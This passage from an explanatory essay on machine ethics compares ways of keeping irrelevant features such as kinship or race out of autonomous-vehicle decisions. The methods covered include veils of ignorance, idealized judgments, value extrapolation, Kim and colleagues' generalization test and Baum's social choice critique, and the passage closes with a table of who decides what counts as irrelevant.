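These chances are the same if the lone person is the decider's sister. Anyone who wants to survive should therefore prefer a decider who diverts the trolley in both cases. None of Huang and colleagues' dilemmas had a relative on the track, so their results don't show how much the veil would reduce people's preference for their own families.

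The veil removes more than kinship. The chances are also the same in the footbridge case, so someone thinking only about survival would want the decider to push the man. People who believe it is wrong to use a person as a means will say the veil has removed something that matters. Engineers who use it to filter out family loyalty are also taking a side in the dispute over intention, perhaps without realizing it.

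Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider a different kind of veil, which hides facts about the patients. People who don't know a patient's race cannot directly favour one race over another. This veil is more selective because researchers can hide race and leave everything else visible, but the visible facts can still include proxies for race.

### Correcting people's judgments

Researchers can also collect ordinary judgments and then estimate what people would have said under better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace the idea to US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

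Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to train a program on a surgeon's judgments about hundreds of imaginary cases, then have it predict what the same surgeon would say if informed, rational and impartial. Their example is a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. If the program's prediction differed from the surgeon's choice, the surgeon would have a reason to think again but would still make the decision.

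They suggest a way to estimate each correction:

- **Ignorance.** Give participants different amounts of information and measure how their answers change.
- **Confusion.** Describe each patient with three, six or nine features and see whether a feature matters only when there are many to consider.
- **Order and wording.** Learn how these affect judgments, then predict what someone who had seen every version would say.
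- **Bias.** Hide the features that people agree are irrelevant, then measure and correct any bias that remains.

They had not tested all of these methods, and the last is the hardest to apply to kinship. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count "favoritism towards oneself and one's family and friends" as a bias. They believe they aren't imposing an outside standard, because people already accept that bias distorts moral judgments. That is plausible for a surgeon, who would hardly cite kinship to defend giving her cousin a kidney. But a father who spares his daughter at the switch may not think his love for her distorts his judgment.

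Even if kinship should make no difference, we still have to choose which answer to correct. At the farmers' market, most people would have diverted the trolley onto a stranger but not onto a parent, child or full sibling. An engineer could apply the answer about strangers to everybody, so that the machine always diverted the trolley, or the answer about close relatives, so that it never did. Someone might defend never diverting it on the grounds that we appreciate the value of a life best when it belongs to someone we love, but that applies to the five as well as the one. Participants in *Hamilton vs Kant* were more willing to sacrifice one for five when all six people were brothers than when all six were strangers, which favours always diverting it.

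Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a less mechanical procedure in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies*. They treat data on public attitudes, such as the Moral Machine's, as one input to a deliberation that also considers people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. The people deliberating adjust all of these until they fit together. Public attitudes would have more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. This procedure would easily exclude hair colour, but it would give the public more say on partiality, because reasonable people disagree about it.

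### Extrapolating what people want

Muehlhauser and Helm take correction much further. They recommend designing a very powerful machine around the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they want to have. They start from the idea that people have desires about their own desires, as when someone wants cake but wishes she didn't. They cite a 2004 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described humanity's extrapolated wish as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wished we were.

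A useful test of whether an influence belongs among a person's values is whether she would keep it if she could choose. Most people would probably not want their judgments to depend on a name that suggests race, or on the order in which they read two stories. A mother is unlikely to wish that she loved her son no more than a stranger's son. Extrapolating her values might therefore leave her preference for him unchanged, or even strengthen it.

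The outcome depends on how the machine combines different people's wishes. Yudkowsky would have it act where those wishes "cohere rather than interfere". One mother's wish to save her son interferes with another's wish to save hers, so neither wish would determine what the machine did. The two mothers might still agree on a general rule, such as that machines should ignore kinship, or that each person's own machine should protect that person's family.

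Muehlhauser and Helm think extrapolating people's values could resolve contradictions in them and leave room for moral progress. They also list unsolved problems, including whose values to extrapolate, which procedure to use, and how far people's values would converge. Nobody can check the result, because nobody knows what they would value if they were better informed.

### Testing the reasons for a rule

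Kim and colleagues, who would not take moral principles from people's judgments at all, write their test of the reasons for an action in logical notation. If agent *a* does A for reasons C, the action passes only if:

◇ₐP( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The symbol ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, P means that what follows is physically possible, ∀x means "for every agent x", and ∧ means "and". The arrow means that the agent takes C as a justification for A. The whole formula means that *a*'s reasons must still be able to hold when everyone who shares them acts on them.

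Kim and colleagues give the example of an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip, including routine ones, because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might stop giving way, and her reason would fail because the siren would no longer save time. Whether other drivers would react this way is a factual question that Kim and colleagues leave to data, which an engineer could collect by studying how drivers respond to sirens.

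The test is not designed to detect irrelevant features and can miss obvious ones. Suppose a programmer who prefers brown hair makes a car swerve towards red-haired people whenever it has to hit someone. The rule passes because every programmer could do the same for that reason without making the reason impossible to act on. With kinship, the result depends on the stated reason. "To keep my family safe" can fail, but "because they are my relatives" passes, since they will still be relatives however many people act on that reason.

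Kim and colleagues have two further tests, one of which requires an action to produce at least as much total benefit as any other ethical option. If diverting the trolley is an ethical option, letting five strangers die to spare a cousin fails this test. But a preference for brown hair could still pass when there is one person on each side, because the total benefit might be the same either way.

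The other test, for autonomy, rules out any action that an agent cannot rationally believe is compatible with people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Kim and colleagues apply it to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian while another car is close behind. Braking might not cause a crash, but failing to brake would certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the driver should brake. In a trolley-style case where somebody is certain to die either way, both options would fail, leaving no options for the test of total benefit, which only compares those that have passed the other tests.

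### Who decides what is irrelevant

A common and correct objection to all these methods is that somebody still has to decide which features are irrelevant. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) shows that designers can't avoid this problem by telling a machine to follow society's views, because they first have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The machine can't settle these questions by consulting society, since it would first have to be told whom to consult. Baum compares this with votes on who may vote, such as those in the United States and elsewhere in which men first gave women the vote.

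A car that learned its driving style from its passengers would take only their preferences into account and ignore everyone else on the road. In Baum's example, passengers may want to drive faster to arrive sooner, while other people have to breathe the pollution. A car that learned from its owner whom to spare would have the same fault, with more dangerous results.

The methods leave the decision to different people.

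| Method | Who decides what is irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Leaving the feature out | The designers, or the survey participants whose answers they follow |
| Legal ban | Legislators, and then the courts that interpret the ban |
| Swap test | Whoever chooses what to swap and what to keep the same |
| "Treat equally" option | The participants, but only for the features the researchers ask about |
| Veil of ignorance | The researchers, who choose what participants must ignore |
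| Idealized judgment | The researchers, who define bias, guided by surveys |
| Collective reflective equilibrium | The people who take part in the deliberation |
| Value extrapolation | People's imagined better selves, as the designers model them |
| Generalization test | Whoever chooses the principles and states the reason for the action |

An engineer who trains a machine on raw choices is also deciding which features count, because she lets in any feature that helps predict the answers. So the objection is no reason to prefer unfiltered data, but it is a reason to care about who makes the decision and whether other people can challenge it. Germany's legislators published their rule, and a later parliament can amend it. The family of a pedestrian killed by a car in Germany could ask a court whether being someone's cousin is a personal characteristic. If a manufacturer had quietly chosen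 the features, the family might never find out that kinship was one of them.
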